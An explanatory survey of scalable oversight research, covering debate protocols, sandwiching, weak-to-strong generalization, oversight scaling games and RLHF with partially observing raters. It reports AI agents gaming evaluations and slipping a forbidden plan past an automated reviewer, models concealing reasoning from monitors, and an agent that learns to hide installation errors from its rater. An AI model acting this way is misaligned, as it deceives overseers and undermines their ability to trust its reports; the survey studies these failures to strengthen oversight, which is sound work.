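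These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning, though it describes it as tempting to conclude that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. The focus on learning seems right, because the theorem shows that a winning strategy exists but not that training will find it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) objects that debate also assumes that one of the two AI systems argues for the truth, although people need oversight most when they can't trust either. Protocols without this assumption require substantially more work from the judge.

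Unlike programs, human judges also tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood might win. Irving and colleagues inferred that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, but they didn't know whether people are above that level.

Irving and colleagues thought of debate while trying to understand amplification, and in theory the two methods could solve a similar range of problems. The main difference is that amplification relies on a person to think of useful subquestions, while debate relies on an opponent to find the weak points. To choose the best of 1,024 holiday destinations by comparing pairs, amplification needs ten levels of subquestions. A debate needs only two statements, since Alice names the best destination and Bob cannot name a better one.

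### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what happened when people played the game as debaters and judges. They found and countered several dishonest tactics. For instance, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which did not know how the debate had continued. But they had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

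Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims: that there is no factor below some number X, and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but can't say which without knowing where the factors are, and no published method can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater can keep splitting whichever claim the honest debater challenges.

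Suppose such an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false. The debate halves it ten times, and each time the honest debater has to guess which half contains the false step. They have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, and otherwise the judge sees a correct step. An honest argument with 1,024 correct steps looks almost the same if a dishonest opponent insists that it contains a mistake. To tell the two apart, the judge would have to check most of the steps.

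Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because judges could learn to distrust arguments like it. But they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The debater picks a relevant claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if their answer is wrong, assumes it is true, and repeats this many times. After ten independent claims, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.1%, so the debater almost certainly has a false claim to build on but doesn't know which one.

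This greatly weakens the PSPACE result for debaters with limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw by searching, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They thought that many important decisions depend on arguments that meet neither condition, and that amplification might have the same limitation.

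A 2024 protocol gets around the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own calculation was short.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's job. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. The debate goes as follows:

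1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average if Bob's probability favours her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or doesn't bet. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, and these imply a new probability for the claim itself. If it has moved in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the size of the move. If it has moved the other way, she loses that amount.
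4. Alice picks one of the subclaims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. The stakes increase each time.
5. At the end, a person judges the last claim. Alice's final bet depends on this verdict.

Suppose Alice's answer is wrong, and she supports it with ten subclaims, one of which is false. Neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. This fits his view that Alice's answer is wrong, so she gains nothing from the comparison in step 3. She might then bet that 90% is too low for one of the subclaims, and let a person judge it. She gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other, so on average she gains

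0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell from the truth. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more if there are few subclaims. Each extra subclaim multiplies their bound on his effort by at least eight.

But Bob could say the same about an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can reject the conclusion while being only ten percentage points wrong about each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if a chance of error of at most ε in each subclaim leads to a chance of error of at most ρε in the conclusion. An argument with ten subclaims, all necessary, has a ρ of 10, and one with 300 has a ρ of 300.

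Evidence that accumulates is more stable. Suppose that 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong, so Bob would have to claim a 25% chance of error in each. This gives ρ = 4, and ρ would be the same for 2,000 out of 3,000 studies. Stability also affects the amount of training needed. With debates of d rounds, it takes on the order of ρᵈ debates before the rewards give a useful signal. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4, and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

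An honest Alice can count on winning only if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly, but a dishonest Alice earns almost nothing on average even if her argument is unstable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore treats stability as necessary for debate to be useful but not for it to be safe.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions, not to each one, and it assumes the person's final verdict is correct. It requires training to reach an equilibrium in which Bob has adapted to Alice. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained small language models in these roles, and training did not reach such an equilibrium. The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of its authors found and corrected. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since introduced a simpler protocol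 for the same class of stable problems, with a guarantee that holds in the worst case.

Prover-estimator debate stops dishonest debaters from benefiting from obfuscation by rejecting long, fragile arguments, including honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wanted to be able to trust some of these honest arguments. Mathematical proofs are an example, since one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use debate for claims that rest on less exact evidence.

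### Is checking easier than doing?

Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all assume that people can check work, or at least parts of it, more easily than they can do it. Leike and colleagues assume this of many tasks, but not all. They support it with the widespread belief that P and NP are different, and with the example of peer review, since assessing a research paper is often much easier than writing one.

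They also make an exception for yes-or-no answers, which can be as hard to check as to work out. If someone asks whether a program is secure, a bare "yes" doesn't help them check that it is. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. Obfuscated arguments weaken this reply, because a dishonest explanation can be easy to produce and very hard to refute.

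Some knowledge may not have an explanation that a judge could follow. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check. Their confidence may come from experience with many similar cases. An AI system could know things in the same way.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much AI alignment research consists of tasks without clear criteria for success, where mistakes could go unnoticed. It also argues that debate and recursive reward modelling lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, 200 studies that share a faulty dataset provide much weaker evidence than 200 independent ones, and a judge who looks at only one of them may not notice the overlap.

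The advantage of checking could also shrink as models improve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed set of checks more often. Using several AI judges doesn't necessarily help. If three judges each have a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority will accept it about 65% of the time, even if they decide independently.

### What the person has to know

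These methods all rely on a person who can judge well with enough help. They don't require the person to know θ from the start, as the human does in the 2016 CIRL game. Someone comparing transit designs, for example, may have no preference at first and form one as the answers come in.

Amplification and debate require more accurate human judgments than CIRL does. A CIRL robot with a good model of the person can allow for the person's mistakes, but in amplification and debate the machine trains on the person's answer or verdict as it stands. A debater, for example, will learn to win over a biased judge by appealing to the bias. The AI systems that help the person therefore have to correct these mistakes before the machine learns from them.

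None of these methods infers a hidden θ from everyday behaviour, such as the office manager's mopping. Two AI systems debating how to clean the office would learn what the manager cares about only from the manager's verdicts. If the manager also wants the robot to leave a colleague's papers alone, the debaters have no reason to consider this until the outcome of a debate depends on it.

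## What supervision experiments have found

Researchers propose methods such as debate for work that people cannot judge. This makes the methods hard to test, because an experimenter has to know which judgments were right. Most experiments therefore give a weak supervisor, either a small language model or a person who lacks some knowledge, questions whose answers the experimenter knows.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

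In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, an experimental design that uses a model more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has memorised a lot of research, some of it outdated or wrong. A method that succeeds in many such tests might also work where no expert exists.

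Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. The non-experts could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced live experts. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. Another answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, although reading one takes 15 to 30 minutes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
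|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Four people alone, answers combined | 66% | 50% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, answers combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The people reading stories lacked only time, so their task resembles the cost version of scalable supervision. With the model's help, their combined answers closed more than four fifths of the gap between the unaided score and the expert score. The exam questions are closer to the competence version, because a few more minutes would not have supplied the missing knowledge. On those questions, the model's help closed half the gap. With four people per task, the comparison is only suggestive.

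Participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether the model contradicted itself. But they also accepted some confident falsehoods that they couldn't check. With the model's help, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. When their combined confidence was at its maximum, 99%, they were right 81% of the time. A system trained on those answers would have learned from wrong labels in almost one in five of the cases where its supervisors were surest.

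The test was also easier than real supervision in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best performer in each of the two groups of five, because both had beaten the model without its help. The researchers did not think chatting with a model would be good enough for supervising more capable systems.

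### Learning from a weaker teacher

A year later, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They wanted to know whether a strong model can learn more from a weak teacher than the teacher knows. The experiment, done at OpenAI, has three steps:

1. A small model trains on correct answers. Its accuracy on new questions is the *weak* score.
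2. The small model labels a fresh set of examples, making mistakes as it goes, and a large model trains on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the *student* score.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct answers. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%. Then PGR = 15/30 = 0.5, so training on the flawed labels gave half the improvement over the teacher that correct labels would have given. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

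The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, though those with teachers close to their own size could recover more than 40%. In the test closest to RLHF, students predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%.

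In his 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, one of the researchers, took this as some evidence that RLHF will stop working once people become the weak teachers. He added that people differ from small models and, in 2024, could usually still tell a good chatbot answer from a bad one.

Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn what the teacher intended without copying its mistakes. A CIRL robot tries to do the same with a person's actions, using an explicit model of how people err. The student has no such model and depends on having already learned the right concept, so that the labels only need to indicate which concept is meant.

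One of their improvements was to reward the student for making confident predictions even when these contradicted the labels. This can be read as a crude theory of mistakes, in which the teacher is probably wrong if a capable student confidently disagrees with it. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the reward raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in ability. For chess, a better method was to train models of intermediate size, each teaching the next larger one. Neither method worked on every task.

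Training a student for longer on its teacher's labels can make it less accurate. With unlimited labels, the student would learn to reproduce the teacher's errors exactly, and its PGR would fall to 0. Burns and colleagues saw the start of this when the gap between teacher and student was large, as the student's accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical bounds that fit this pattern. They imply that the teacher must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train on its labels for too long.

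The experiment's results may be too optimistic for two reasons. The large models were trained on human writing that already contained human-level answers to many of the questions, but no text contains superhuman answers. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, so they may copy their supervisors more easily than these models did.

### Why debate helps on some tasks and not others

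In the first experiments on debate, people debated questions about stories, and the debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a clear positive result with language models as debaters. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. Each debater argued for one of two answers over three rounds, and a separate program marked which of their quotations came from the story.

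For comparison, some judges consulted a single model, whose assigned answer was wrong half the time. Others saw only the question and the two answers.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing. The judge became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers did. This supports debate's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, at least when someone is there to refute it. Human judges' confidence was also more useful than in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. When the researchers discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

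Much of this success depended on the quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story to support it, and the judge would have had no way to find out.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the result extended beyond hidden stories. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as both debaters and four language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task. Compared with a judge who simply answered the question alone, it did as follows:

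| Judge | Judge cannot see the source text | No source text to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

When the text is hidden, a debate gives the judge missing facts that the judge can recognise as relevant. On the other tasks, the judge has the same information as the debaters but less skill, and an argument about a difficult proof may be as hard to follow as the proof. Khan and colleagues' large gains are therefore weak evidence that debate helps judges who can see everything and still not understand it. Even on the hidden-text tasks, judges who were allowed to read the text did better than judges who only heard a debate about it.

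Another possible explanation, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates. If so, some training in judging might improve the results.

Another comparison bears on whether debate would make a good training signal. When a single adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges were about as easily convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one, so training on their verdicts would have reinforced the adviser's errors. In a debate, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

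The debaters in both papers were existing models that were prompted, not trained, to debate. Their developers had already trained them to be honest, and a model trained to win debates might behave differently.

More recent evidence on persuasion suggests that having an opponent matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed questions with a language model that argued for either a true or a false answer. Falsehoods persuaded people who were initially unsure as well as truths did. The truth had an advantage only with people who were already confident of it, yet 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The truth's advantage was also smaller when the persuader was a language model than when it was a person. People talked with only one AI system, so these conversations resemble the single adviser more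 than a debate. The results suggest that unsure judges could not rely much on their own ability to spot a lie.

### Critics and readable solutions

Debate is an elaborate way to have one model criticise another. Leike described a simpler experiment at OpenAI, in which people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded their changes. OpenAI then trained a *critic* model to point out flaws in a way people found helpful, and the critic became much better at finding inserted bugs.

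The harder test was whether the critic helped people judge if a program was correct without running it. They did better on average with its help, but the difference was small enough to have been chance, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". A critic that people like and that finds more bugs does not necessarily make them better judges. The inserted bugs may also have been unlike those that models produce themselves.

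Another OpenAI experiment used school mathematics problems to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. An honest prover tried to solve each problem and convince a small verifier. A sneaky prover tried to convince the verifier of a wrong solution, and the verifier learned to tell the two provers' solutions apart. Unlike debaters, the provers never answered each other or swapped roles.

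People with 45 seconds per problem then judged the honest prover's solutions. They became more accurate and faster as training went on. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people became less accurate at judging its solutions, so ordinary training can make supervision harder even as the answers improve. The honest prover's solutions were more readable, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness. Leike thought letting the model work privately before writing a readable solution might recover some of the loss.

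This training requires problems with known answers. The experiment did not test whether readability carries over to problems without known answers. If it does, people could write training problems for a subject they understand and use the resulting model on a subject they don't.

### As the gap widens

Most of these experiments compare one supervisor with one system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as a system pulls ahead of its overseer. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it:

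- *Mafia*: villagers try to identify a secret killer among them.
- *Debate*: a judge tries to pick the debater with the correct answer.
- *Backdoor Code*: a reviewer looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program.
- *Wargames*: a monitor tries to keep an AI system from escaping from a fictional company, while a third model narrates the events.

They rated players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

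p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins one game in 11. Each model also had a general rating, based on how it compared with other chatbots, and the researchers fitted lines to show how skill in each game rose with that rating.

In Debate, more capable models were better judges, but their arguments as debaters were no harder to judge, which is what supervisors would hope for. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer, mainly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no harder to spot than working ones from weaker models.

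Engels and colleagues then asked how well a chain of overseers would do, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one, as in recursive reward modelling. A chain narrows the gap in ability between each overseer and the model it oversees, but oversight has to succeed at every step.

Suppose a task favours the overseer enough for the overseer to win half the time against a system 400 points ahead in general ability, and that skill at the task rises point for point with general ability. With one intermediate model, each of the two overseers faces a gap of 200 points and wins about 76% of the time, so both succeed with probability 0.76², or 58%. With two intermediate models, the probability that all three overseers succeed drops to 56%. If the task favours neither side, a chain lowers the chance of success, from 9% for a single overseer 400 points behind to about 6% with one intermediate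 model.

Using the fitted lines and the best chain length for each game, they estimated the following success rates for a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is by far the highest, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%. The estimates fall further at larger gaps. Nobody ran the chains, so the estimates are calculated from single games. They assume that the links fail independently and that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested. The opponents were also prompted to play a role, so the exact percentages probably won't apply to real oversight. The broader warning that a chain amplifies each overseer's advantage or disadvantage depends much less on these details.

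A weak overseer can do better when someone can identify harmful actions afterwards. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, weaker overseers kept the rate of violations by a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent close to a limit the researchers set. The method becomes more cautious after each violation it observes, so it depends on someone finding out which actions did harm.

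Overseers may also have less evidence to examine in future, which would limit how much a skilled judge can help. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. It found that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

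### AI systems as safety researchers

In some of the newest experiments, AI agents do part of the safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten faults that existing tests can measure, such as deception, flattering the user's opinions and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results.

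The score is similar to the performance gap recovered. For each test, it is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that a method closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scores zero overall if it fails to improve the result on even one test.

The agents improved the target models on all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

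That comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. The result is still good evidence that agents can do useful safety work when they can test whether they have succeeded.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, they designed training data to imitate a test or tried to get a forbidden plan past the automated reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from an attempt they had flagged, but they warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

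Much safety research has no such test, so someone has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well models can make this judgment. They collected 92 pairs of proposals for experiments and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the benchmark kept only labels in which they had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

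Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and one scored below it.

A model that guessed on 92 pairs would have a standard error of about five percentage points, so a score of 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing. The drop in November may be partly noise, but the shortfall from 77% is harder to explain as noise. TASTE measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not whether the experiments they preferred turned out to be useful, so a model with better judgment than the researchers could lose points for disagreeing with them.

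Together, the two studies suggest that the current limit on automated safety research is evaluation. The agents could search through hundreds of methods because a test scored each one. Choosing which tests to build, or which problems matter, takes the kind of judgment that models still did poorly on.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a supervisor can remain reliable no matter how capable the system becomes. A proof checker such as Lean tests each step by fixed rules, so it needs no mathematical insight and doesn't depend on the prover's honesty.

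OpenAI tested this at scale in October 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reported that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

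That is roughly 325 papers, which leaves about 400 for people to read. At a week per paper, one expert would need about eight years to read them. A checker deals with both versions of scalable supervision at once, because it is inexpensive to run and no step is too difficult for it to check.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof checker will reject a formal proof with a wrong sign in one of its steps, but it cannot catch a wrong sign in the theorem's statement if the altered theorem is also true.

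People therefore still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a formal version accidentally counted 1 as a prime, it would be a weaker claim, and even a correct proof of it would not settle the conjecture. The designer who rewarded a cleaning robot for using bleach made the same kind of mistake. Such mistakes are much easier to find in mathematics, because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof and experts can read it.

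The checker lets people supervise work beyond human ability without inferring human values. It has no θ and no human model. It works because mathematicians can write down exactly what counts as success, which an office manager cannot do for a clean office or city planners for a good transit system. But where an exact statement is available, people can safely use work they could never have produced or followed. This shows that the competence version does not always require a machine with a model of what people want.

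### What laboratories use

Researchers proposed debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling in 2018. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* stated that there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, which introduces a 2026 study of weak-to-strong supervision, describes scalable oversight as something people have discussed largely in theory. The experiments covered here are consistent with that. Khan and colleagues ran debates without training anything on the verdicts, as did Kenton and colleagues. Leike presented the critic and the readable solutions as research.

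Chen and colleagues came closest to training a commercial model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found a set of about 2,400 examples that raised the early version's score on a safety audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after its full safety training, scored 72%. The experiment was an early one, ran alongside the real training process without replacing it, and covered only the ten faults in the study.

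However, whether the October statement is true depends on what counts as a protocol. Leike said in 2024 that developers used models as reward models, as monitors of deployed systems and for *constitutional AI*, in which a model gives feedback according to principles that people have written. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists constitutional AI as research on scalable oversight, because the principles partly replace continuous human judgment. By that broader definition, laboratories have used scalable oversight in training for years. The statement holds for methods in which AI helps a person judge difficult work, though it covers only what laboratories have published, which may not be everything they do.

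Laboratories also use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems outside training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, as saying that Anthropic had reached a stage where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. That process does not require anyone to understand the code, so its safety depends on how well the automatic reviewers recognise the cases that need human review.

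## Models that contain both problems

In the CIRL game of 2016, the person sees everything that happens, and the robot knows everything except the goal. In most experiments on supervision, the goal is clear, such as picking the right answer, but the person lacks time, facts or skill. Since 2020, researchers have also studied models in which a machine must learn a goal from someone who can't see everything it does. Combining both difficulties in one model makes it easier to see whether solving one would solve the other.

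### Learning and acting together

RLHF and similar methods first learn a reward and then train a machine to pursue it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) showed that this amounts to an assistance game with two separate phases. In the learning phase, the robot asks questions and the person answers, and nothing else in the world changes. In the acting phase, the robot acts and the person tells it nothing more.

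An assistance game doesn't need to separate learning from acting. Shah and colleagues gave an example of what a robot can do only if it doesn't have to finish learning before it acts. The robot has to bake a pie while the person who will eat it is at work. It can make the crust straight away, because every pie needs one, and ask about the filling later. It needs to ask how to dispose of spoiled food only if an ingredient turns out to be spoiled. If the person comes home and helps, the robot can learn what they want from the fruit they pick up.

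Merging the phases can save people's time. Suppose ten things could go wrong with the pie, each with a 10% probability, and the robot needs one answer to handle each. Asking everything in advance takes ten questions, while asking only when a problem comes up takes one on average.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that assistance problems take far more computation than reward learning, since the robot has to plan for every answer it might receive, and they don't want researchers to abandon reward learning. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same obstacle and add that the assistant needs an accurate model of the person. Merging the phases may also remove a safeguard. Carroll points out that an explicit reward function is easier to interpret than a policy, so people can examine a learned reward before any machine acts on it.

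Reward learning is therefore a special case of assistance. But the person in the pie example knows which filling they like and will notice if they get the wrong one, so the example leaves out the main difficulty of supervision.

### Ratings from people who see only part

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied RLHF with raters who see only part of what happened. The machine sees the full sequence of states s, while the person sees only an observation o, such as a log file. The person forms a belief B(s′ | o), which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might explain the log, and judges the work by its expected value:

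G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

G is the true total reward. Standard RLHF assumes the person saw everything, so it learns G_obs and trains the machine to produce work that looks good.

The person overestimates the work by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the one that is really best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the machine increases the average overestimate and looks better as a result of its choices.
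- *Overjustification*: the machine reduces the average underestimate but does worse work. Their analogy is a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

If RLHF prefers a policy that isn't really the best, that policy provably shows at least one of these failures, assuming that what the person sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise.

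In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The agent can turn off error messages before trying to install CUDA. If it does and the installation fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the driver. The person who sees this log thinks the two explanations are equally likely.

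| What happened | True value | Value the person estimates |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the driver | 1 | −2 |

The estimate of −2 is the average of −5 and 1. If the installation works half the time, the two ways of attempting it compare as follows:

Errors shown: true value 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, estimated value 3.5

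Errors hidden: true value 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, estimated value 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, even though the person suspects a hidden failure half the time. With these values, showing errors would earn the better rating only if the person suspected a hidden failure more than five sixths of the time.

More suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation works 10% of the time and the person is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1, but the person would estimate that at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors shown is worth only −2.5, but the person would also rate it at −2.5, the highest rating available. The agent therefore overjustifies its behavior by attempting an installation that will probably fail, with errors visible, to show that it isn't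 hiding a failure.

A person who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly would avoid both mistakes, because their ratings would be right on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### What no number of ratings can reveal

Research on CIRL suggests a remedy: giving the machine a correct model of the person, including what the person can't see. Lang and colleagues also analysed this case, assuming that the machine knows the person's beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons. The machine can then work out the value of each outcome, except for an unimportant constant and what they call the *ambiguity*, which matters. The ambiguity consists of all the changes to the values that cancel out on average under the person's beliefs, whatever the person observes.

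In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned error messages off. Suppose the person thinks both equally likely. In truth, either kind of success is worth 11. But the person would give exactly the same ratings if a success were worth 21 with error messages off and 1 with them on, because the average is still 11. A machine that settled on those values would calculate:

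Errors hidden: 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8

Errors shown: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5

It would hide errors, and further ratings of the same kind would never correct it.

Lang and colleagues tested the remedy in four small simulated cases. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the version given the person's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attributed one of these three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity remained. The remedy failed in the case described above with a 50% chance of success, where the agent kept hiding errors.

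When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the person's beliefs lead only to small errors in the inferred values. But somebody still has to specify what a person believes after seeing each possible log, and this may vary between people. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining easily collected ratings based on partial views with a few that take more effort and are based on full views. In the CUDA example, a full view would show whether error messages were on, so the person could rate the two kinds of success separately.

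In this model, the machine fails to learn the goal because supervision is limited. The person knows what they want, but they never see the difference between two outcomes, so they never express a preference between them. Giving them a better view of the work can reveal that preference, which even a better inference algorithm can't recover from their ratings.

### An assistant that hides things to be helpful

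Lang and colleagues' agent hides errors because RLHF gave it the wrong objective. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked what an assistant would do if it shared the person's objective exactly. Their *partially observable assistance game* adds to the CIRL game a set of possible observations for each player and a rule that gives the probability of each pair of observations after the players act. RLHF is one such game, in which the person sees two attempts at a time and can only say which is better.

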